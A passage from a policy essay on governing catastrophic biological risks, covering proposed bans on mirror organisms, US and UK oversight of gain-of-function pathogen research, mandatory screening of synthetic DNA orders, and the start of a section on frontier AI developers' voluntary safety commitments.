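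The United States went further on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal agencies to fund dangerous changes to microbes, and a footnote puts the creation of mirror organisms in that category. One agency had funded this work seven years earlier. Like the NIH guidelines of 1976, however, the policy does not bind laboratories without federal money. It only strongly encourages them to adopt equivalent oversight, though neglecting this may count against later applications for federal funds. According to another footnote, stopping such research at every American organisation would take a statute.

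Several people have proposed binding rules. Adamala and colleagues recommend that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria "not be permitted" and ask governments to consider new laws, including controls on a few of the necessary components. Kalra and colleagues want American policymakers to start work on legislation and treaties now because both take so long. They suggest beginning by seeking joint restraint with China. Others have suggested a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention, according to BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026). No government had passed a ban when Huxiu published *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news report on the American policy.

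### The dissenters and the problem of where to draw a line

Some scientists think the danger is overstated. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short mirror-image proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. He expects drug-resistant natural pathogens to be far worse than mirror bacteria. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin suggested that mirror bacteria would compete poorly with natural ones and that it was very early to raise the alarm.

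Perrin's evidence does not flatly contradict the 2024 analysis, which says only that mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. Researchers can study much of what is in dispute with individual molecules, without making anything alive. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for such work.

A legislature may not need to resolve the dispute before banning the organism itself. Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, so a ban would give up no benefits for at least a decade, and the legislature could repeal it if Perrin turned out to be right. Even a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe would justify a precaution that gives up so little.

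Restricting the research that leads up to a mirror bacterium would mean giving up more potential benefits. Scientists disagree most about the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that assembles proteins in every cell. Some see it as a useful tool for making medicines, while others think it has little benefit of its own and would be a large step towards a mirror cell. Speakers at a US National Academies workshop disagreed about the risk, and one point recorded there was that it was too early to identify ways to reduce it. Gérard Escher, an adviser at the Geneva science-diplomacy foundation GESDA, argued for a few clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping global frameworks, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

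A narrow line is easier to agree on, but it may come too late. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the *Science* article, told BBC Science Focus that a line should not lie just before the bad outcome, because even a slight breach would then put the world at risk. The American policy is open to this criticism because it covers only research that seeks to create a mirror organism or has a substantial risk of doing so. It probably would not cover a laboratory that made a mirror ribosome to produce medicines, even though the results could make it easier for someone else to create a mirror organism. A legislature could ban the creation of mirror organisms now and leave the earlier steps to guidance while scientists work out which of them matter.

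### What happens when somebody can profit

The present halt is easy to keep because breaking it would bring nobody any reward for years. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in ten to 30 years. Cuéllar and colleagues think a concerted effort with $500 million to $1 billion in funding, possibly helped by artificial intelligence, might bring the date forward. The American grants of 2019 totaled less than 1 percent of the lower figure. A project that large would need a major funder and would be hard to hide from the small group of experts who could do the work, many of whom have publicly opposed it.

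Each of these conditions could change. In March 2026 the UN board warned that continued progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, which would widen the range of people who might try. Suppose a mirror bacterium would be worth $200 million to a drug company as a way of making medicines. If it costs $500 million to develop, the company would lose $300 million, so it will leave the project alone even if its managers think the warnings are nonsense. If the cost falls to $50 million, the company would gain $150 million, and it will hold back only if something outweighs that gain. The threat of losing federal research money for up to five years might deter a large university, but it wouldn't deter a company that has never had a grant.

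In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, John Glass, another of the *Science* authors, imagines such a company promising to build completely safe mirror life and asking the public to trust its containment. Its managers might believe this. Kalra and colleagues expect the people most likely to break the halt to be those who reject the warnings, think they can control the risk, or want a weapon.

Recombinant DNA went through this change in the roughly three years between the pause and the race for the insulin gene, but the San Francisco team could destroy its bacteria and start again. Cuéllar and colleagues treat voluntary commitments by scientists and funders as a first step towards government action to ensure that nobody creates mirror bacteria. They also warn that some scientists may already want to protect their own research, even where it would help someone build a mirror bacterium. A ban will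 probably be easier to pass now than after companies have invested in the technology and can lobby against it, as scientists lobbied against the bills of 1977.

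## Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

By late 2011, two teams of virologists had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu passes between people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. The US government had funded both teams. When the teams tried to publish, officials asked a biosecurity advisory board what should happen to the papers.

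The board had no power over the research or the journals. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how the board first advised the journals to leave out certain details, then in March 2012 supported publishing revised versions in full, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. The affair showed that the United States had no general policy on creating pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

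People usually call this work gain-of-function research. The term is misleading because, strictly speaking, it covers any change that gives an organism a new or stronger property, and most such changes are harmless to people.

### The pause of 2012

In January 2012 the lead scientists and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day pause on any research likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They defended their work as safe and important but accepted that the public needed time to debate it. They extended the pause and ended it after a year.

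Like the biologists who paused in 1974, the flu researchers gave up little, because the two teams had already done the disputed experiments and expected to go back to work. They also decided for themselves when the conditions for resuming had been met. Twenty-two virologists announced in 2013 that they were interested in doing similar research on H7N9, another bird flu. *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen* (Klotz and Sylvester, 2014) pointed out that there were no international rules for deciding whether such a project should go ahead.

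### Conditions on public money

In February 2013 the US health department, which includes NIH, issued a framework for H5N1 projects. It defined which research needed extra review, listed criteria that every such project had to meet, and required approval from officials above the funding agency. Later policies followed the same pattern.

One criterion was that the virus could have arisen through natural evolution. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important of the seven. If a virus is very unlikely to evolve naturally, a laboratory that makes it creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, and the research will probably not help against a real outbreak.

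In 2014 federal laboratories reported a series of accidents. Staff had shipped live anthrax that they believed was dead, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. That October the White House paused federal funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The health department ended its pause in December 2017, when it adopted a broader review framework. The other departments did not adopt one, so the pause stayed in force for them.

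| Period | Measure | Who decided whether work could go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 to January 2013 | Voluntary pause on making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | The researchers |
| From February 2013 | Extra review of H5N1 projects, soon extended to H7N9 | The health department |
| October 2014 to December 2017 | Pause on federal funding for enhancing flu, SARS and MERS viruses | Heads of funding agencies, who could allow urgent exceptions |
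| From December 2017 | Review of projects expected to produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen | The health department |
| From May 2025 | Wider review under a policy published in 2024 | The department funding the work |
| From May 2025 | Suspension of "dangerous gain-of-function" projects | Funding agencies, under a presidential order |
| From July 2026 | Ban on funding such projects, with joint review of borderline ones | Funding agencies, advised by a single review body |

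Like the NIH guidelines of 1976, every government measure in the table works through federal money, so none covers companies that pay for their own research. The president can change the terms of federal grants but cannot regulate privately funded work unless a federal statute allows it.

Funding conditions have an advantage over most statutes because they can apply to funded research in other countries. One of the two H5N1 teams worked in Rotterdam, where American law would not normally apply to a laboratory.

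A federal statute requires laboratories to get approval before holding certain listed pathogens, known as select agents, even if their research is privately funded. The list includes some hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19, but it cannot easily cover pathogens that nobody has made yet.

### The funder as its own overseer

An agency that funds research wants it to succeed, which makes it a poor judge of whether the research is too dangerous. The 2013 and 2017 frameworks addressed this by moving the decision up to the health department. However, the department reviewed only projects identified as covered by the framework, and NIH decided which of its own grants were covered.

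NIH's funding of research on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology shows how much depended on that first decision. NIH concluded that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework applied, but it required the institute to stop and report back if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. At a 2021 hearing, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had paid for gain-of-function research, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute responsible, denied it. Epstein attributes the dispute to the ambiguity of the term, which Paul used to mean any work that made a virus more harmful and Fauci used to mean work that required the department's review. Epstein thinks NIH was entitled to read the rules as it did, given how much judgment they called for.

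The health department reviewed only four projects in seven years under the 2017 framework. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of another, and rejected the fourth. Yet when researchers asked biosafety professionals whether their institutions did work that might create pathogens covered by the framework, 63 of 361 said yes. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution, and others may have misunderstood the definition. If the respondents understood it correctly, the department never reviewed most of the research that the framework was meant to cover.

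When the government gave institutions a formal role in 2014, it justified leaving so much to them by arguing that they knew the research in their own laboratories best and were best placed to promote responsible conduct (Federal Register, 2014). The same could be said of the nuclear operators who inspect one another through INPO. But INPO sends outsiders into every plant, whereas a university biosafety committee mostly reviews its own colleagues' research.

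### Once in 33 billion years

How strict the rules should be depends heavily on how likely a pathogen is to escape, and estimates of that likelihood differ by a factor of millions.

In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that one laboratory working for one year had a roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic, which would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. They multiplied the chance that a worker would become infected during that year (about 0.2 per cent, based on records from high-containment laboratories) by the chance that one infected worker would start a widespread outbreak (5 to 60 per cent, based on models of flu).

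A summary by Daniel Rozell, quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*, puts the expected deaths from this research at between 2,000 and 1.4 million per laboratory-year. The lower figure looks too high, since 0.01 per cent of 2 million is 200, but even 200 deaths a year would be an extraordinary toll for one laboratory.

Ron Fouchier, who led the Rotterdam team, replied in 2015. Starting from the same data, he argued that his laboratory's special precautions made an accident far less likely, and estimated the risk at one pandemic every 33 billion years. That is an annual chance of about 3 in 100 billion, 3 million to 33 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

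Suppose that a laboratory's research saves an average of 100 lives a year by improving vaccines. On Fouchier's figure, even a pandemic that killed 1.4 billion people would add only about 0.04 expected deaths a year, so the research is well worth doing. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, the research would cause at least twice as many expected deaths as it prevents.

The estimates differ mostly because they make different assumptions about how well safety precautions work. Lipsitch and Inglesby used the record of high-containment laboratories generally, and a laboratory with better equipment and training should have a better record. But an estimate as low as Fouchier's requires several precautions that almost never fail together. If the chance of a pandemic starts at 1 in 10,000 a year, and each precaution independently stops nine out of ten accidents, then seven precautions reduce it to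 1 in 100 billion. But if one accident in a thousand gets past every precaution, perhaps because a worker does not know that a sample is dangerous, the chance cannot fall below 1 in 10 million a year, however many precautions the laboratory adds. That risk is still small, but it is more than 3,000 times Fouchier's figure.

In the contamination reported in 2014, staff handled what they believed was a mild flu strain, so they had no reason to take the precautions meant for H5N1. Because one mistake can defeat several precautions at once, estimates that depend on many precautions failing independently are hard to believe. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure could still be too high for the best laboratories.

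The government commissioned a third estimate from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and it is much closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon put the annual chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent, or one every 1,000 to 50,000 years. Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents. Fouchier's figure covers only accidents, so it omits the risk of misuse, which would remain even in a perfectly run laboratory.

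### What accidents can teach

Experience will not settle this dispute soon. Ten laboratories working for ten years accumulate 100 laboratory-years. If the risk of a pandemic is 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year, the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, there is a 90 per cent chance that none results in that time. It would take about 3,000 laboratory-years without a pandemic to cast serious doubt on even that figure, and ten times as many to cast the same doubt on the bottom of the range.

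Smaller accidents are more informative. Officials can count infections among laboratory workers to improve their estimates of the first of Lipsitch and Inglesby's two probabilities. They cannot safely learn the second, the chance that an infected worker starts a wider outbreak, by waiting to see what happens. The counts also depend on honest reporting. Institutions with NIH support must already report significant accidents involving engineered genetic material within 30 days, and the more serious exposures immediately. In August 2026, NIH proposed extending its rules to research with many natural pathogens and requiring reports of every incident in the two highest levels of containment (NIH, 2026). These duties would remain a condition of NIH funding, so a private company without that funding could have the same accident and not have to tell NIH.

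Correcting mistakes after an accident and holding someone liable both require knowing what went wrong, but people may learn little even from the worst accidents. COVID-19 began in the same city as the Wuhan institute, which studies and engineers coronaviruses. Many virologists think that the virus reached people through an animal market, and others suspect a laboratory. NIH has said that the viruses in the project it funded were too genetically different to have produced the pandemic virus. According to Epstein, there was still no definitive evidence either way five years into the pandemic, and it remains unknown whether laboratory rules had anything to do with it.

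### From review to prohibition

In 2022 Congress told the White House to set a government-wide policy for reviewing federally funded research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The policy, published in May 2024, covered moderately as well as highly virulent pathogens and ended exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance. It also dropped the No Blue Sky principle, a decision Epstein found hard to explain. Without it, scientists could argue that basic knowledge might one day be valuable enough to justify creating a pathogen that would never have arisen naturally.

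The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The order also set a 120-day deadline for the White House to replace the policy, but the replacement took more than 14 months.

The July 2026 policy that replaced the earlier framework also bars federal money for creating mirror organisms. The U.S. Government defines the prohibited research as work that could have serious consequences for society and that changes a pathogen in any of several ways, such as making it more transmissible or resistant to treatment. A single government-wide body must first review any project that might fall into this category. Each year, it can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declare that their work is not covered. This is a sensible response to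 the earlier framework's record of four reviews in seven years.

The policy also requires grant recipients to accept that their compliance is material to the government's payments under the False Claims Act. Under that law, anyone who knowingly lies to obtain federal money can owe three times what the government lost, and a whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf. Universities with federal life-science funding must also report dangerous research that someone else pays for, though they don't have to stop it.

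The new "independent third-party review body" is less independent than its official title suggests. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, but the funding agencies set it up, and it gives them a recommendation.

The government is still putting the policy into practice. The review body was due by 18 October 2026 and the agencies' guidance by 17 November. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to create their own review committees. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* says projects flagged under the 2025 order will stay paused until NIH sets its own requirements.

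### An independent board

Critics of NIH want to take the decision away from the funders. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), introduced by Rand Paul and the Democrat Gary Peters, would create a nine-member Life Sciences Research Security Board as a separate agency. Its members would include five scientists and two national security experts from outside government. The bill would bar agencies from funding high-risk research without the board's approval, and bar their employees from trying to influence its decision. Anyone who had worked for the government, or taken part in federally funded high-risk research, in the previous three years could not serve as the board's director.

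A Senate committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2 on 30 July 2025, having approved an earlier version in the previous Congress, according to Herrin's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*. A House member has introduced a companion bill. In late May 2026, the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker showed no progress beyond the committee. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

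The board would be independent, unlike the 2026 review body, but it too would control only federal funding. The bill therefore would not change the rules for private research, even though only a statute could regulate it.

Epstein suggests an approach that might not need a new law. The government could add enhanced pandemic pathogens to the select agent list, defining them by how easily they spread and how much harm they do instead of by name. Creating one without federal approval would then be illegal, whoever funded the work. But this definition leaves a lot to judgment, and courts may strike down a rule if scientists cannot tell from it what they are allowed to do. Vagueness is less of a legal problem in a grant condition, because scientists usually risk losing only the money. If this approach fails, Epstein proposes that Congress put the basic duty in a statute and leave the details to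 regulations.

### The case against rigid rules

Many virologists object that pandemics also arise naturally, and that preparing for them requires understanding how viruses change. In 2014 a group called Scientists for Science, which included the leaders of both H5N1 teams, argued that such research was essential and could be done safely. The group added that its benefits were often unexpected, so nobody could weigh them accurately beforehand.

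The American Society for Microbiology warned that the 2026 policy defines several categories of research broadly, and that shutting this work down will impede the response to future outbreaks, according to a statement quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research generally, according to Huxiu.

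The projects that the government suspended in 2025 give these critics some good evidence. Huxiu reports that about half of the 40 projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If a laboratory worker caught a modified strain, health officials would probably have time to trace the worker's contacts and contain it. Correction after the fact might well work for much of this research, so the case for prohibiting it in advance is weak.

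Even people who want stricter control dislike the wording. Lipsitch told reporters that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict. It prohibits a category of research outright, but under a footnote to the definition, officials should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. Officials could therefore use the definition to block work on drug resistance in an ordinary disease, or use the footnote to allow work on a potential pandemic virus.

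This is an argument for a narrower rule, which could still be binding. The Senate bill is also broad. It covers any experiment that "may enhance" the transmissibility or virulence of a long list of pathogens, including plague and nearly all influenza A viruses apart from seasonal flu, but allows the board only 25 staff besides its director. If dozens of institutions do such work, scientists could wait a long time for a decision, possibly during an outbreak.

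In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) propose a more discriminating test, based on the Nuremberg Code for medical experiments, under which research that puts lives at risk is acceptable only if its benefits are large enough to offset the danger and no safer research could provide them. Most tuberculosis research would probably pass because it risks so little. Creating a new pandemic virus would have to meet a much higher standard. The unexpected discoveries that Scientists for Science emphasised would seldom be enough, since almost any research might produce them, including research that endangers nobody.

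### Britain's inspectors

Britain regulates laboratories regardless of who funds their research. Under the Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, anyone who plans to genetically modify a microbe must first assess the danger and assign the work to one of four classes. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, must consent before work in the two most dangerous classes can start. Its inspectors can order a laboratory to stop, and ignoring the order is a crime. HSE does not fund this research, so it has no stake in a project's success.

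The British system therefore avoids both main weaknesses of the American one. But HSE mainly checks whether a laboratory can contain a pathogen. Much as in the United States, the system largely leaves it to funders and universities to judge whether the results could help someone make a weapon, or whether the experiment is worth doing.

Britain had a statute but still repeated the American mistake of letting a funder oversee itself. In August 2007 foot-and-mouth virus, which infects livestock, escaped from a research site at Pirbright in Surrey, probably through leaking drains. The agriculture ministry had licensed and inspected the site while being a major customer for its research. An official review found that these roles conflicted, and HSE took over the inspections. By then vets had ended the outbreak by slaughtering the animals on the affected farms and restricting the movement of livestock.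 The government would have had no comparable way to stop an escaped flu virus that spread between people.

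## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Funding agencies and inspectors oversee laboratories that disclose their work. Someone who wants to build a virus as a weapon will keep the work secret, but may still need to buy DNA. Biologists seldom make long stretches of DNA themselves. They send the sequence they want to a company, which makes the DNA and posts it to them. Researchers use this synthetic DNA to develop medicines, gene therapies and crops. Some laboratories also own a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory.

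Screening consists of two checks that a supplier makes before filling an order. First, software compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and an expert examines any worrying match. Second, the supplier checks that the customer is genuine and has a legitimate use for the material. A vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so a supplier cannot judge an order by its sequence alone.

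DNA suppliers can act as gatekeepers earlier than the stem cell journals can, because they can refuse an order before making the DNA. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the key chokepoint, where a digital sequence becomes physical material. But a buyer refused by one supplier can try hundreds of others.

### Two decades of voluntary screening

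In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA, and in 2006 a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer. Companies acted before governments did. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private groups wrote screening software in the mid-2000s and suppliers formed consortia to use it. The main one, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, wrote a common protocol covering what counts as a match, what to do about a doubtful order and which records to keep. The consortium wanted to stop buyers from shopping around for a lenient supplier. Its members now include BGI, one of China's largest suppliers.

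The US health department first published screening guidance in 2010, as voluntary best practice, and updated it in 2023. Britain followed in October 2024 with its own voluntary guidance, *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, which addresses everyone who sells or uses the material in the country. The UK government has said elsewhere that wider access to synthetic DNA might bring "a small increase in biosecurity risk". The small size of the increase is a weak reason for stopping at guidance when the possible harm is a pandemic.

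In April 2024 a White House framework added some pressure by requiring researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. Suppliers attested to their own compliance. Eurofins Genomics Blue Heron, for example, states on its *Sequence Screening* web page that it complies and promises to update the statement if it stops complying.

The executive order of May 2025 that suspended funding for dangerous pathogen research also gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework. They missed the deadline, and the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* criticized the uncertainty over which standards applied. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 18 months after the order. The delay shows that officials can leave soft law unsettled, even though its defenders praise how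 quickly it can be revised.

### The weakest supplier

Screening software is fairly cheap, and some of it is free. The larger expense is the skilled staff who review doubtful orders, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). A supplier might charge $100 for an order, spend $1 of that on screening and make $5 in profit. A rival that doesn't screen can charge $99 and make the same profit. Nearly all customers are honest and get nothing for the extra dollar, so many will choose the cheaper supplier.

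A DNA supplier that pays for screening may not even improve safety much, because a dangerous buyer it turns away may simply go to a competitor. A nuclear utility, by contrast, makes its own reactor safer by training its operators well, whatever other utilities do. If nine suppliers out of ten screen their orders, the tenth can undo much of their work, and a single unscreened order may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

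Mehta and Hopkins report that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, while smaller ones did so inconsistently. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) found public evidence of screening at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. Some of the others may screen without advertising it.

Screening is still useful when only some suppliers do it. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out 2030 targets on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the industry only just met both targets, and the second applied to the suppliers that screen, a supplier picked at random would stop a dangerous order 72 per cent of the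 time. A buyer who could try three suppliers without consequences would have a 63 per cent chance of success. If police stopped the buyer after the first refusal, the chance would be 28 per cent. Reporting refused orders therefore matters almost as much as refusing them, though 28 per cent is still far too high for a possible pandemic.

American nuclear operators cooperated because they feared that one company's accident would ruin them all, but that fear is weaker among DNA suppliers. If investigators traced a pandemic to a DNA order, every supplier would probably face strict laws. But they might never trace it, as the unresolved argument over the origin of COVID-19 suggests, and a small company might expect to escape blame.

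### Why suppliers ask for a law

Several companies that screen voluntarily want governments to make screening mandatory. Twist and Ginkgo, two American biotechnology companies, have endorsed screening bills. In June 2026 leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for a legal requirement. The other signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped to organise the letter. The AI companies have their own interest in a requirement, because screening puts a safeguard that others pay for between their models' advice and a physical pathogen.

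The suppliers have a commercial motive to support the main Senate bill. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) notes that many leading American companies already meet the bill's standards. The bill would therefore cost them little, while their cheaper rivals would have to start paying to comply. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, count this more equal competition as one of the bill's benefits.

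Some suppliers began screening orders in the late 2000s, when much of the market did not, and kept paying for it. Mehta and Hopkins attribute this to the suppliers' concern about their reputations and future regulation, as well as about the danger.

The two motives would lead companies to favor different rules. A company that mainly wanted protection from competition would welcome expensive paperwork. A $50,000 annual audit adds $50 to each order for a supplier with 1,000 orders a year, but only five cents for one with a million. A company that mainly wanted safety would prefer rules that small suppliers could afford and tests that it might fail itself. Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could entrench the large suppliers. They recommend public technical standards and a competitive market in outside screening services, so that small suppliers don't have to build their own systems.

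Both motives are probably at work, and a selfish one is no reason to reject the law. Suppliers that want to stop rivals from undercutting them need a law that requires every supplier to screen, and so does a public that wants no unscreened orders. The request is also evidence about soft law, because it comes from people with long experience of running it, and many of them do not think it is enough.

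### From guidance to duty

The American policy of November 2026 replaces self-attestation with outside checks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the screening standards and verify the screeners, and the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers, according to the CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers on the list must check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run a job unless a verified screener has authorised it, apart from some limited offline use. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* report.

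Like the rules on pathogen research, however, the policy depends on federal funding. An estimated 25 per cent of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A supplier that serves only private customers can ignore the policy, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that such a supplier has little reason to bear the cost. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to pass a law that covers every supplier.

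In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would require the Commerce Department to issue screening regulations. The House has its own bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wrote on 12 November that Congress should merge the two and aim to pass the result early in its next term.

The European Commission proposed a binding duty to screen orders in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. It would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the European Union, and national authorities would audit suppliers according to risk. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act* adds that the proposal covers benchtop machines.

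Britain has not gone as far. According to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), a minister said the science department had invited the Centre for Long-Term Resilience to present its study of the costs and benefits of screening. In August, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said ministers were considering legislation, possibly by adding screening to existing laws.

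| Measure | Whom it covers | Main penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK guidance | Suppliers and users in Britain | None | Published 2024, voluntary |
| US policy | Recipients of federal life-science funding and, through them, their suppliers | Loss of funding, and up to five years without more | Issued, in full force from October 2027 |
| US Senate bill | Suppliers, whoever their customers are | Fines of up to $750,000 | Not passed |
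| EU Biotech Act | All businesses making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5 per cent of worldwide annual revenue | Proposed, adoption expected in 2027 |

The figure for the Senate bill comes from PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which gives a lower maximum of $500,000 for individuals. Regulators could fine a supplier before it had sold anything dangerous, so the fine only has to exceed what the supplier saves by not screening orders.

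A small supplier with revenue of $1 million a year might save $20,000 by not screening. A fine of $750,000 would deter it if the chance of paying was above about 3 per cent a year. The European maximum is a percentage of revenue and would be $50,000 for the same company, so the chance would have to be above 40 per cent. Such a fine is a severe threat to a large company, but the weakest supplier in this industry may well be small. A power to stop a supplier from selling would be a better backstop than either fine.

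### What it costs and how far it reaches

Franz and colleagues cite an analysis for Britain in which screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Such a figure depends heavily on how likely the analysts think an attack or accident is, and nobody knows that likelihood well. If the benefits are proportional to it and the true likelihood is a quarter of the estimate, each £1 brings only about 88 pence in benefits. Delays to legitimate research also count against screening, and 王 reports that Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the American policy to give university biosafety staff much more work.

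Enforcement abroad is harder. China and India have large markets but no national screening policy. New Zealand's government has proposed requiring screening, but its bill has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms.

But a large market can extend a law's reach. American customers make roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers would have to comply with an American law to sell to them. Mehta and Hopkins think such a law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. That assumes foreign suppliers would also screen some of their other customers, which they might not do unless the law required it. Suppliers with no American or European customers would remain out of reach. Still, there is less reason to fear that regulation will drive an industry abroad when companies that leave must still comply.

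### A fixed duty and a changing list

Most screening software looks for sequences that resemble known pathogens and toxins. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but keeps its dangerous function. A statute that named the sequences to check for could be out of date within a few years. Technical thresholds also change quickly. The 2024 framework would have had suppliers screen sequences of at least 200 letters at first, and sequences of at least 50 about eighteen months later.

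Drafters therefore put the duty to screen in the law and leave the technical details to an agency. The Senate bill would have the Commerce Department write the regulations, and NTI wants them reviewed every two years. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), urged Congress to put both the duty and a process for updating the guidance into law. Officials could then respond to new threats without new legislation, and a new president could not simply drop the duty. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* (Franz, 2026) reports that a separate 2025 House bill would have NIST develop technical standards. Standards alone would not require suppliers to use them.

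Regulators can improve these details before anyone makes a pathogen, because NIST can test screeners and suppliers and correct the standards when the tests reveal failures. EBRC (2025), a research consortium in engineering biology, wants NIST to work with companies to define dangerous sequences by the hazard they pose, not only by the organism they come from.

That work needs money every year. The American policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy said that funding was uncertain.

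## Voluntary commitments by frontier AI developers, 2023 to 2026

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI want a law requiring every DNA supplier to screen its orders, but their own companies work mostly under voluntary commitments. These companies are frontier AI developers, the small group that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, they and their rivals have made a series of public commitments about how they will train these models.

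*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* compares six ways of governing powerful technology, including European legislation and the rules for American sentencing software, and finds that the voluntary commitments of frontier AI developers have the weakest design. It also describes these commitments as the mechanism that actually governs the most capable AI systems.

### Eight promises to the White House

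In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024.

The most important promises for catastrophic risk were to test models before release for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, to share information about risks with governments and other companies, and to protect unreleased models from theft. The companies also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what their models could do, study AI's risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

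The commitments were to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Tech Policy Press's *How tech companies can make recent AI commitments count* welcomed the commitments but found them vague or incomplete on accountability, enforcement and timelines. It also noted that American legislation might take a long time.

The July version, oddly, covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not apply to a company that just caught up with the leader. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best model.

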